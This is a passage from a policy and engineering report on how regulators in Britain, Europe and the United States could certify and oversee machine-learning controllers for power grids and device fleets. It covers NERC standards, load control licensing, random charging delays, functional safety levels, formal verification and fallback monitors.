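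The operating credentials standard, PER-003, requires all three kinds of company to staff their real-time control desks with people who have passed an exam to earn a NERC certificate. A learned controller can't hold one, but the standard doesn't ban automation. For decades, automatic generation control has adjusted power stations every few seconds without anyone approving each adjustment, while a certified operator watches the overall result and can step in.

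Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must also assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory describes the main tool, real-time contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of lines, generators and other equipment to check whether the grid would remain secure. A learned controller that acted every four seconds could make 450 adjustments between assessments. More seriously, the analysis predicts what happens after a fault, and the controller would also respond to the fault. If the simulation left out the controller, the grid could appear secure on the assumption that the controller would do nothing.

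### How far the standard for automatic schemes would fit

NERC already has a standard for remedial action schemes, which detect particular conditions on the grid and respond automatically. For example, if two lines out of a region fail while carrying heavy flows, a scheme might disconnect 500 MW of generation before the remaining lines overload. The current version of the standard, PRC-012-2, covers a scheme from design to retirement.

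| Duty | What the standard requires | Fit with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Review before use | The owner submits the design, and the reliability coordinator normally has four months to review it. The owner must resolve any problems and get approval | Works for a frozen version; too slow for monthly retraining |
| Tolerance of failure | The grid must still perform acceptably if one component fails when needed, or malfunctions and sets the scheme off by mistake | Covers broken hardware; less clear on a bad output from working hardware |
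| Investigation | The owner analyses each operation, or failure to operate, within 120 days | Works if the owner records the inputs and model version |
| Periodic evaluation | The planning coordinator checks at least every five years that the scheme still does its job and doesn't interfere with others | Useful, but the interval is long for a model trained on an older grid |
| Functional test | The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every twelve if its possible impact is limited | Confirms that signals and switches work; samples only a little of the learned behaviour |

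As written, PRC-012 would apply to very few learned controllers. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" system conditions, whereas a learned controller usually responds to whatever combination of measurements it receives. The definition also excludes ordinary generator controls and automatic generation control. A neural network that decided when to disconnect a power station after specified line failures would probably count, but one that adjusted the output of fifty batteries all day probably would not, even if it controlled more power.

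The standard handles retraining better than the European connection rules do. An owner must obtain a new review before putting a "functionally modified" scheme into service, and NERC's definition of that term includes any change to the logic beyond correcting existing errors. New weights would almost certainly qualify, since they change how the controller turns measurements into actions. To claim the exception for correcting errors, a vendor would have to show that the new weights changed nothing else, which would be hard. Continuous learning would be practically impossible, because each change to the controller would need a new approval.

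The rule on component failure needs the most adaptation. Owners of conventional schemes usually satisfy it by duplicating relays and communication links. Running the same neural network on two computers would protect against a broken computer, but both would give the same wrong answer to the same unfamiliar input. Protecting against that requires a fallback controller built differently, or a limit on what the neural network can do. NERC could require this protection with a fairly small change, by treating an incorrect output from the learned component as a failure that the grid must withstand.

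PRC-012 is also evidence against Ofgem's argument that detailed rules would need to anticipate everything. The standard requires an independent reviewer, a specified tolerance of failure and a further check later on, but it doesn't list the conditions that a scheme may respond to or the technology it may use. A regulator could demand the same of any learned controller that could disconnect, say, more than 300 MW, without having to predict how the software might go wrong. This would be expensive, and four months per version would discourage useful updates as well as risky ones, so the threshold would need to be high enough to exempt small controllers.

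### From NERC's white paper to New York's audit

NERC's main publication on AI in control rooms is a November 2024 white paper, which created no duties. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, quotes the observation in its summary of the paper that staff need increasing attention and abstract reasoning for real-time operation, which leads many in the industry to consider AI. NERC has also told the US Department of Energy that it supports new technologies that make the grid more efficient and reliable.

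Later industry work has concentrated on advice to human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas system operator, presents machine learning as decision support that offers real-time insights and recommendations. NERC does not appear to have issued a mandatory standard specifically on AI by December 2026. That was reasonable while AI only advised certified operators, because existing standards already covered the person who acted on the advice, but it will become less reasonable if utilities let the software act.

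NERC's standards also exclude most local distribution, which the states regulate. They would largely not cover a learned system that reroutes power around a fault on a neighbourhood line, like the one at Entergy Louisiana. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that New York regulators launched an audit on 17 September into how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, because they believe its increasing use creates new risks to critical infrastructure.

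An audit could produce a reliable list of the learned systems that can operate equipment, though it wouldn't make any controller safer by itself and isn't a system of prior approval. The most useful list would separate software that only advises from software that acts, and record how much power each system can affect and who can switch it off. It would need regular updates because a vendor can turn advice into automatic action by changing a setting.

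### Whether an operator can supervise what it cannot inspect

There are good reasons to rely on operator accountability. The operator knows its network, can refuse to buy a product and suffers the consequences of a bad choice. Holding it responsible also spares the regulator from judging neural networks and prevents the operator from blaming its software. Operators already depend on weather models they can't fully inspect and on experienced engineers who can't always explain their judgement.

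The main objection, raised by the UK government, is that a control room operator could be formally responsible for security but unable to scrutinise an AI system that processes thousands of variables per second. A controller that acts every four seconds takes 21,600 actions a day. A person who checked one action per minute for an eight-hour shift would check 480, or about 2% of the day's actions. Operators also get worse at the job with less practice. CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, warns that reducing human oversight can weaken people's understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations. Ofgem adds that human oversight can fail because people trust the AI too much or too little.

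Penalties give an operator a reason to choose safe software, but the operator can do so reliably only if it can tell which software is safe before it buys. A dangerous controller and a sound one might perform equally well for years if they differed only in their response to a rare fault. The operator would then learn about the difference from an outage, and any fine would come after people had already lost power.

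An operator can supervise a learned controller without access to its weights or an understanding of why it acts as it does. The operator can cap the controller's output, limit how fast that output changes, and have a separate monitor hand control to a fallback controller when either limit is exceeded. These measures work well for a single battery plant, where the worst permitted action is easy to calculate. They work less well for a controller that switches lines across a region, because a switching action that is harmless on one day may overload a neighbouring line on another.

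The government's call for evidence suggests staged deployment and shadow operation, in which the controller receives live data and proposes actions but has no connection to the equipment. Engineers can compare its proposals with their own decisions. A shadow trial would catch many ordinary mistakes, but because the proposals are never carried out, it can't show how the grid or other automatic controllers would react to them. The next stage therefore has to be real control over a small amount of power, with the limit rising as evidence accumulates.

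Existing licences and standards are probably adequate for slow decisions if staff have the time and knowledge to reject the software's advice. Fast controllers that can affect a large part of the grid need conditions that apply before they go into service, and PRC-012 is the best existing model for those conditions. Operators could ask for many of the same protections in their contracts, including notice of new versions and access to logs, but an operator with few alternative vendors may not be able to insist on them.

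## Rules for aggregators and other firms outside the licensed utilities

An aggregator's software can switch thousands of batteries and chargers that belong to other people, even if the aggregator owns no wires or power stations. In Britain, aggregators can currently do this without a licence, but the government plans to require one from March 2028. It already requires new home car chargers to include a safeguard against switching at the same time.

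A fleet can cause trouble even when it works correctly. Wholesale electricity prices in Britain change every half hour, and the UK government's Smart Secure Electricity Systems consultation, *SSES* (2025), warned that these changes could trigger large automatic shifts in demand. NESO could pay for extra reserve to cover them. The government wants 10 to 12 GW of flexible demand by 2030, up from 2.5 GW in 2023. If 12 GW were available, only 15% of it would have to shift at once to match the 1.8 GW loss that the system must withstand.

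### Who would need a load control licence

The government consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 and announced its decisions on 7 August in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's response, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026). The licence covers two roles, and one firm can perform both. A load controller creates a signal that changes how an appliance uses electricity, or alters such a signal to change its effect. A flexibility service provider signs the contract with the customer. The rules apply to home-scale car chargers, private electric cars, heating appliances such as heat pumps, and home batteries.

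The government's examples show who would count as a load controller.

| Activity | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| An aggregator tells a charger to stop until midnight, or caps its power between 5 and 7 pm | Yes |
| An intermediary changes the power level or times before the signal reaches the appliance | Yes |
| A company sends only prices, weather or carbon data, and the appliance decides how to respond | No |
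| A manufacturer's cloud software runs an appliance purely for the household's benefit | No, under a proposed exemption |
| A telecoms company delays messages to manage traffic on its network | No |
| A manufacturer sends a firmware update that doesn't change the appliance's load control response | No |

Whether a software vendor counts as a load controller depends on who runs the model. A vendor that hosts the model and sends charging schedules to appliances is a load controller. If the vendor sells the software to an aggregator that runs it, the aggregator creates the signals and the vendor needs no licence, even if only the vendor knows how it trained the model. Some respondents asked about a vendor that sends the aggregator a target for the fleet's total demand, which the aggregator then turns into commands. The government's examples don't settle whether that vendor is a load controller.

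A learned model inside an appliance is hard to classify. A manufacturer could change how 200,000 batteries respond to the same price by sending out a retrained model in a firmware update, but neither the price nor the update is clearly a load control signal. One respondent wanted the licence to cover software and firmware updates, but the government did not adopt this suggestion.

The exemption for household benefit comes from a notice issued the same day, also part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026). A firm would lose the exemption if it traded in the wholesale market, sold services to NESO or a network operator, or had a contract with such a trader for the use of the load control. The government argues that the licence should concentrate on flexibility that supports the electricity system, and that regulating ordinary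 device optimisation could discourage innovation. This makes sense for software that helps a heat pump run efficiently, but it is less convincing for grid stability, because frequency responds to the size and speed of a change in power, whatever its purpose. A manufacturer that charged 2 GW of home batteries at the cheapest moment could disturb the grid as much as an aggregator doing so for a trader.

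### How the thresholds work

Load controllers of all sizes would need a licence unless exempt, but those controlling 300 MW or more would face stricter cybersecurity requirements. The 300 MW refers to the combined maximum rated capacity of all relevant appliances, so 60,000 appliances of 5 kW each would reach the threshold even if most were idle.

This measure probably understates what batteries can do. A battery that goes from full discharge to full charge changes the grid's balance by twice its rating, so a 290 MW fleet could cause a 580 MW swing. The threshold also applies to each firm separately. Four aggregators with 290 MW of batteries each would all fall below it, but if they ran the same vendor's model and it failed in the same way, the combined swing could reach 2.3 GW. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), Ofgem's decision on how it will run the licensing scheme, reports a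 related argument from respondents that megawatts alone are not a reliable measure of risk and that checks should also reflect factors such as the complexity of the automation.

The government is also considering exempting firms below a threshold of 1, 5, 10 or 35 MW, because the licence could cost some small companies more than 10% of their revenue. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimates that 35 MW is about 5,250 car chargers. That many chargers are unlikely to affect national frequency, but they could overload local equipment if they were all in one town. The government acknowledges this risk but considers a test based on location too complex for the first phase of licensing.

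### Duties on grid stability and cybersecurity

Load controllers would have to join the agreements behind the Grid Code and the Distribution Code, and comply with the sections that apply to them, which don't exist yet. The government is working with NESO and the network operators on the initial changes, but intends to leave specific requirements to the bodies that manage the codes. These bodies are better placed than ministers to set technical limits, but unless they act in time, a firm could hold a licence in 2028 with no numerical limit on how fast it may change the load it controls.

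A separate condition, the load control check, is closer to a safety duty. A load controller would have to consider how an instruction could affect the appliance and the electricity system, and take appropriate steps to make adverse consequences less likely. It would also have to use trusted data sources and check the data for irregularities. Some respondents found the wording too broad. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero replied that firms would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable risks, but would not be accountable for matters beyond their reasonable control.

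It is uncertain how this would apply to a learned controller. The firm may be unable to foresee which combination of price, weather and battery charge will make its fleet switch together, but it can foresee that the fleet might do so, since government papers describe the danger. The sensible reading is that foreseeing the general danger is enough, and that a firm should add a ramp limit or a similar safeguard even if it cannot predict the trigger.

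The cybersecurity duties are much more detailed. Firms below 300 MW would have to assess themselves against a government profile each year, obtain an independent audit, and report significant incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The UK government estimated the cost at about £210,000 in the first year and £132,000 a year after that, but thought these figures were probably too high. Larger firms would move to the Network and Information Systems Regulations, the UK's cybersecurity rules for essential services. These duties would make it harder for an attacker to take over a fleet, but they would not prevent a firm from running a badly trained model.

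Licence holders would also need enough capital to meet the liabilities they can reasonably anticipate. The government chose not to set a minimum, to avoid discouraging new firms. An aggregator may not anticipate having to pay for a blackout, so the condition does little to ensure that it could pay for one.

### Enforcement and timetable

Once the licensing requirement takes effect, controlling load without a licence or an exemption will be a criminal offence. Ofgem will have its usual enforcement powers over licensees, but for the first one to two years after the transition period it plans to concentrate on helping firms comply, though it may still take enforcement action where the risks are significant. Its initial priorities are cybersecurity, fair treatment of customers, and firms' operational, financial and managerial controls. Grid stability is not a separate priority, perhaps because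 the codes don't yet contain anything for Ofgem to enforce.

If Ofgem hasn't processed an application within nine months, the applicant will automatically receive a licence. This protects firms from having to shut down because of the regulator's backlog, but it also means a firm could start operating a large learned controller under a licence before anyone has fully assessed its application.

The government planned to put the regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026. Applications are due to open in March 2027, and the licence will become compulsory in March 2028, a few months later than the government first proposed. Firms below 300 MW will then have 18 months, until September 2029, to meet the cybersecurity profile.

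### The random delay for car chargers

Britain has a more direct remedy for synchronised switching. Under the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, a new home or workplace charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it changes its charging rate. The charger must also allow the maximum to be raised remotely to 1,800 seconds. The owner can override the delay, and it doesn't apply when the charger is providing fast services such as frequency response, which a ten-minute wait would make useless. The rules don't cover public chargers or rapid chargers of 50 kW or more.

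Suppose 343,000 chargers all receive a command to start charging at 7 kW at midnight, which adds 2.4 GW of demand. If the delays are spread evenly over 600 seconds, the increase is:

2,400 MW / 600 s = 4 MW per second

About 570 chargers start each second, and chance typically changes that number by only about 24, so the ramp is smooth. No charger needs information about the others, and the delay works even if the aggregator's software is faulty, as long as the software can't switch it off.

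The full 2.4 GW still arrives within ten minutes. Across a large fleet, the delay acts roughly like a moving average, which removes fast swings and leaves slow ones. For a regular swing that repeats every P seconds, with a maximum delay of T seconds, the share that survives is approximately the absolute value of:

sin(πT/P) / (πT/P)

A 600-second delay leaves no more than about 3% of a swing in demand that repeats every minute, but about 83% of one that repeats every half hour. A fleet controller trained to reduce charging costs could therefore comply with the rule and still learn to concentrate its demand in the same cheap half-hours. If several aggregators trained their controllers on the same prices, their fleets might all charge in those half-hours without the firms communicating. The delay would make the start and end of each block of charging more gradual, but NESO would still have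 to supply the peak, and local cables would still have to carry it.

An aggregator can also bypass the charger by starting and stopping charging through the car's own software. Home batteries are another gap, but the UK government intends to require a ten-minute random delay in new regulations for smart appliances. The regulations will cover batteries, electric heating and chargers, with minimum requirements from 31 December 2027. According to the law firm CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*, the new regulations will absorb the existing charger rules. Because the delay is built into the appliance, it would also limit sudden switching by manufacturers that don't need a load control licence.

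### Access to markets in Europe and the United States

The EU's planned network code on demand response is mainly about letting aggregators compete. ACER sent its proposal to the European Commission in March 2025. The code would set common rules for how a fleet qualifies to sell balancing and local network services, and how buyers measure the demand it has shifted. It would also require transmission and distribution operators to coordinate, so that one operator's request doesn't overload the other's network.

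The proposed European code would let a distribution operator check whether using a fleet of devices would cause local problems, and restrict its use where necessary. This would deal with clusters of devices in one town better than the current British licence does. But the checks would cover the service and the location of the devices, and the code would not create a European licence for the firm that controls them. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the code by early December 2026, so national rules still determine much of what an aggregator must do.

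In the United States, FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, requires the regional system operators under FERC's authority to open their markets to groups of small devices with a combined capacity of as little as 100 kW. The aggregator is the system operator's single point of contact and is responsible for dispatching them. The local utility has up to 60 days to review whether the devices could endanger its network.

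Order 2222 requires an aggregator to keep its list of devices up to date, for example when it adds ten batteries, but has no comparable rule for replacing the software that controls the whole fleet. The order also did not add aggregators to NERC's register of companies with reliability duties, so their obligations come mostly from market rules and agreements with utilities.

Implementation of the order has been slow and uneven. California and New York opened their markets first. PJM has scheduled full participation in its energy market for February 2028, and the two system operators covering most of the central states don't expect full implementation until 2029 or 2030. Texas is largely outside the order because FERC doesn't regulate its wholesale market.

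### NERC's extension of reliability duties to data centres

Data centres are a recent example of regulators extending reliability duties after disturbances. NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) papers from April report that, since 2022, NERC had analysed numerous events in which computational loads disconnected from the eastern and Texas grids. Planning studies had not predicted the losses. NERC also surveyed grid companies about large loads and found that they generally lacked adequate procedures for this new kind of load.

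The papers include a draft of NERC's third Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which was due to be published on 4 May 2026. The draft calls for seven actions, including annual stability studies, a commissioning process for data centres, and direct communication between data centres and grid control rooms. Planners should also find out how quickly each site can change its demand, what voltage would make it disconnect, and whether its owner uses it for AI training, cryptocurrency or ordinary computing. A change to a site's settings or parameters could trigger a new review. A similar rule would be useful for aggregators' software, because an update can change a fleet's behaviour without adding any equipment.

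NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because data-centre owners are not on its register. The companies must acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to carry out the recommendations. A transmission owner can put the recommendations into its own connection requirements, which is the main way the alert could bind a data centre.

NERC is now trying to bring data centres under its standards directly. *Reliability Compliance Update*, a September PJM presentation (Mali, 2026), describes two proposed classes of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. Three draft standards would apply to the integration of their sites. One covers connection studies and modelling data, another covers communication and responses to grid operators' instructions, and the third covers protection equipment and disturbance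 recordings. Comments and first ballots on the drafts were due by 18 September 2026. NERC's technical committee was also consulting on whether to start work on a separate standard for how data centres perform during a disturbance.

*Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) cites the sudden loss of data-centre demand in Virginia to argue that policy must address how data centres operate, not just what they cost. The new registration would not cover aggregators, because the proposed definition limits a computational load site to buildings or installations at a single location, and an aggregator's batteries may be in 400,000 homes. To register aggregators, NERC would need a test based on the total power a firm can switch, much like Britain's 300 MW threshold.

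## Certifying control software that was trained rather than written

A plant owner could pass every grid-code test, and a British aggregator could obtain a load control licence, without anyone estimating how often the software fails dangerously. Other industries have made such estimates for decades as part of functional safety. The main functional safety standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Grid codes don't generally require a plant controller to meet it, but it is the obvious starting point for certifying a learned controller.

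### What a conventional certificate proves

The standard mainly covers equipment that detects a dangerous condition and acts on it. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) gives the example of a pressure vessel with a programmable controller that shuts a valve when sensors detect dangerous pressure. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text (Lundteigen, 2026), adds that ordinary control functions also count if safety depends on them running continuously, as in railway signalling. A learned controller that keeps a power line from overheating might qualify on that ground, but one that only picks the cheapest hours to charge a battery would not.

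Engineers analyse the risk and then assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a maximum failure rate.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed, if needed no more than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, in more frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
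| SIL 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate these rates mostly for hardware, because valves and sensors wear out at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it causes a failure every time the triggering conditions recur. Lundteigen notes that reliability calculations can't always include such faults. IEC 61508 deals with them by prescribing how a team specifies, writes, reviews and tests its code, with stricter methods at higher levels.

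A SIL 2 certificate for conventional software is evidence that the developers used methods the profession considers adequate for SIL 2. It isn't based on millions of hours of observed operation, so anyone who demands statistical proof from a neural network is asking for more than conventional software usually provides. But the conventional methods rely on a reviewer tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and a trained network has no such code.

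Engineers had a similar argument in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electromechanical relays in safety systems. According to Lundteigen, critics objected that software was harder to understand and verify, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and that updates might introduce new ones. The industry developed the IEC 61508 standard and now uses programmable controllers routinely. Neural networks could gain acceptance the same way, although those earlier controllers were easier to certify because they ran logic that a person had specified.

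### What the standards say about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which Lundteigen still uses, barely mentions AI. Its software tables mark one technique, AI for correcting faults, as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Read literally, that entry doesn't cover a learned controller, and a developer can still use a technique marked this way by justifying it to the assessor. IEC (2025) circulated a draft third edition for voting. The accompanying draft guidance on reliability calculations (IEC, 2025) covers how to estimate failure rates from field data and bound them statistically.

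The fullest international treatment is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces word for word. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. It puts AI technology in Class I if developers can apply existing safety standards to it, Class II if they can't but other methods can achieve the necessary properties, and Class III if no adequate methods are known. It also grades how the AI is used, from making decisions inside a safety function to being separated well enough that it can't affect one.

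A vendor might get a small frozen network into Class II. A controller that keeps learning would have much more difficulty because, according to the report, continuous improvement moves its behaviour away from what the testers examined. The report also lists the risk that a model will overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. For instance, a controller trained only on British records from 2020 onwards would have no example of the load shedding of 9 August 2019.

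ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), that would contain requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional functions that keep an AI system safe, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Developers would use it together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says it applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part by early December, so certifiers still have no finished requirements to assess AI against.

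### Why running the controller for long enough is not practical

A vendor could try to avoid the problem by measuring the failure rate directly. If dangerous failures occur at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n independent hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

To show a failure rate below one per million hours, the limit for SIL 2, the vendor needs about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or some 340 years for one unit. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. SIL 3 would take ten times as long.

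An aggregator with 400,000 home batteries accumulates 3 million battery-hours in seven and a half hours, but the formula assumes those hours are independent. That is reasonable for some hardware faults, since a loose connection in Leeds has no effect on a battery in Bristol. If every battery runs the same model, however, the model's errors are not independent, because all the batteries receive the same price and measure almost the same frequency on a given evening. A model that mishandles that combination will do so 400,000 times, so an evening without failures is little more than one successful test.

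Statisticians have an approximate correction for this. If the outcomes of N devices have a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent devices:

N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

If failures among 400,000 batteries have a correlation of just 0.01, the fleet provides about as much evidence as 100 independent batteries. It would need 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, to produce the evidence it seemed to gather in an afternoon. For simultaneous switching, the failure that matters most to the grid, the correlation is close to 1, so the fleet provides about as much evidence as a single battery.

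Updates weaken the evidence further. If the vendor retrains the model every month and all the batteries receive the new version, the count of operating hours restarts about every 730 hours. A month without failures gives an upper bound of 3/730, or about 0.004 failures per hour, which doesn't rule out a fleet-wide failure every ten days on average. For conventional code, a vendor can often reasonably argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, because an engineer can identify what the change affects. That argument is harder to make for retraining, which can alter every weight in the network.

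Simulated hours are easy to generate, but the resulting failure rate holds only for the mix of conditions that the simulator generates. Tests must also look for errors in the data and the learning process as well as in the code, according to Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024) in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*. They add that machine-learning tests often produce more false reports of bugs than tests of conventional software. They surveyed about 110 people who use or develop machine learning for grids, just over half of them from system operators and utilities, and 65% of respondents named poor data or the lack of links between data sources as a barrier. Cremer and colleagues want shared facilities where operators can split the cost of testing. These would help with the other problems but would not supply the missing centuries of operating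 experience.

### Proving a limit on the network's output

Formal verification replaces the statistics with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. It works best on networks made of simple units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Suppose a battery controller has two such units, and x is the amount by which frequency exceeds 50 Hz, anywhere from 0 to 0.5 Hz:

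h1 = max(0, x)

h2 = max(0, x − 0.2)

power absorbed in MW = 100 × h1 − 100 × h2

An engineer who wants to prove that the battery never absorbs more than 30 MW can proceed as follows:

1. Find the range of each unit. Here h1 lies between 0 and 0.5, and h2 between 0 and 0.3.
2. Combine the extremes. The largest h1 with the smallest h2 gives 50 MW, which is a valid upper bound but too loose to prove the claim, because those two values never occur together.
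3. Split the problem according to whether the second unit is active. Up to 0.2 Hz it is inactive, so the power is 100x and can't exceed 20 MW. Above 0.2 Hz it is active, the two terms in x cancel, and the power is exactly 20 MW.
4. Take the larger result. The battery never absorbs more than 20 MW, so the claim holds for every frequency in the range, including those nobody tested.

A network with 150 units has up to 2^150 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10^45, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Verification software uses loose bounds like the one in step 2 to discard large groups of combinations, and splits only the cases that the bounds don't settle. The time this takes varies greatly between networks.

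Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied exact verification to neural networks that choose how much each generator should produce. The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, and the largest test grid had 300 nodes. The solver searched all demand patterns within a set range for the worst breach of the grid's limits. The proven worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst found by sampling, which is a strong argument against relying on random tests alone. The worst predictions occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the one being verified reduced these errors.

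*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) later presented a faster way to verify neural networks that choose a dispatch meant to remain secure after a fault. The method expresses the worst breach across all the lines as extra layers at the end of the network, so that a verifier running on graphics processors can check every line in one calculation. In some cases it was more than 100 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver.

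These experiments used a simplified model of the grid that ignores voltage changes, reactive power and losses, so the proofs would not cover the excessive voltages that spread the Iberian blackout. The proofs also cover only one decision at a time. A controller could satisfy every limit at each step and still cause a growing oscillation, because each action changes the measurements that determine the next one.

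A certifier could accept a proof that a specific frozen version of a network keeps its output within a limit over a stated range of inputs. The certifier would also need evidence that the verification software is reliable and that the plant's computer performs the same arithmetic that the proof assumes. The vendor could rerun the proof for each retrained version, perhaps overnight, which suits frequent updates better than a four-month review. The proof would not cover a faulty meter or an input outside the range, and it would be of little use if the engineers had chosen the wrong limit.

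### A monitor with a fallback controller

In the 1990s, nuclear engineers found that the code in proposed digital replacements for analogue safety circuits was too large to verify formally, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a group of control-system suppliers supporting research by Tim Roxey, a former NERC security chief. For some systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers enclosed the complex device in a simpler protective one that they could test fully.

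A fallback controller applies the same principle to learned software. Suppose a battery plant must keep the flow on a line below 100 MW. The monitor reads the flow every 0.1 seconds, the fallback controller needs another 0.2 seconds to take effect, and the learned controller can raise the flow by 50 MW per second. In the worst case, the flow rises by 50 × 0.3 = 15 MW after it crosses the monitor's threshold. So the monitor must switch to the fallback controller at 85 MW, and the learned controller can't use the last 15 MW of the line. If the plant limited its ramp to 10 MW per second, the margin would be 3 MW. After the switch, the fallback controller reduces the flow at a fixed rate and keeps control until an engineer finds out what happened.

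The certifier can then treat the learned controller as untrusted and apply IEC 61508 to the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, which are all conventional. Evidence about the learned controller still helps, because it reduces the testing needed. If the controller issues a dangerous command at most once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses at most one in 100 of them, the combined rate is at most one in a million hours, provided the two failures are independent. Demonstrating the controller's rate takes 30,000 failure-free hours, instead of the 3 million needed to demonstrate the combined rate directly. That is still nearly three and a half years for one unit, so many vendors would probably prefer to rely on the monitor alone and certify it to a higher level.

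Using a monitor to approve a learned controller's commands is probably the most practical option available now for a single plant with clear physical limits. Its weak point is that the monitor may not be independent of the controller. If both read the same faulty meter, the monitor will approve the controller's bad command.

Fleets of home batteries are harder to protect because no fallback state is always safe for the grid. If 400,000 batteries are each supplying 3 kW and their monitors all switch them to idle at once, the system loses 1.2 GW, two-thirds of the sudden loss that Britain must be able to withstand. The fallback controllers would need random delays or gradual ramps to avoid this. A monitor in each home also can't detect commands that are dangerous only in combination, so the aggregator would need another monitor for the whole fleet.

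The suppliers' briefing would instead bar generative AI from acting alone in high-consequence control systems, and would be more open to deterministic machine learning, where the same input always produces the same output. Determinism isn't a good test of safety, though, because a frozen network can be deterministic and still give the wrong answer to an input nobody has tried.

### Assurance cases and staged approval

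An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, argues that AI development differs so much from the methods in conventional standards that developers need alternative safety arguments. It groups the evidence under ten headings, including data, security, human factors and maintenance, and cautions that following its advice alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

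The best-known template for the learned component is AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, which for the battery plant above might look like this:

| Stage | What the developer would need to show |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the controller does in the plant, and how it could contribute to overloading the line |
| Safety requirements | A measurable limit that prevents the overload, such as a maximum ramp |
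| Data | Training records that include faulty meters, nearly empty batteries and unusually low demand |
| Learning | Reasons for the choice of network and training method |
| Verification | Results on data that the training team never used, with formal proofs where feasible |
| Deployment | The same behaviour on the plant's own computer, and a response to inputs outside the tested range |

An assurance case appeals to certifiers because it can combine kinds of evidence that are each incomplete. A formal proof can cover the normal range of inputs, a monitor can handle the rest, and operating records can show how often the monitor intervenes. Aviation regulators are developing a comparable process called learning assurance.

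The quality of a safety case depends heavily on who writes and reviews it. AMLAS doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how much evidence is enough, and a vendor writing its own case has an incentive to stop early. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. An independent reviewer paid to look for missing hazards would reduce this risk, but few people understand both neural networks and grid stability well enough to do this.

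In a paper for CIGRE, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose a process that moves from written requirements to offline development and then to supervised operation on the live grid. At explicit points along the way, a project must stop if it hasn't met the criteria. The team includes researchers, equipment manufacturers and a German network operator. Their case study uses AI to find the best protection settings, which determine when a relay disconnects a faulty line. This is a sensible first application because an engineer can check the proposed settings in a conventional simulation before loading them into the relays. Engineers can't check each action in advance when a controller acts every second. The process also ends with supervised operation, so it leaves open what evidence would justify removing the supervisor.

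A one-time approval also becomes less reliable as the software and the grid change. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, written for the British technology trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) argues for continuous monitoring. Buckley also notes that most infrastructure companies buy AI from others, and suggests that suppliers reuse assurance evidence to avoid duplicated work. Reuse makes sense for a description of how the vendor trained its model. It is riskier for test results, because a controller that worked well at one 50 MW battery plant may face quite different conditions when an aggregator runs it in thousands of homes.

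### Ofgem's consultation on AI assurance

Ofgem is considering what evidence energy companies should have about their AI systems. The work builds on its existing AI guidance, which it expanded to say more about transparency and explainability after workshops in January and February 2026. In June it issued a call for input, *AI assurance* (2026), which described assurance at five stages, from design to periodic review, and suggested methods such as stress tests, adversarial testing and independent audits. Ofgem wanted assurance to cover how the whole system behaves under real conditions as well as how the model performs. It also reported that the sector had no shared understanding of what counts as sufficient evidence and only limited ways to monitor AI performance in real time.

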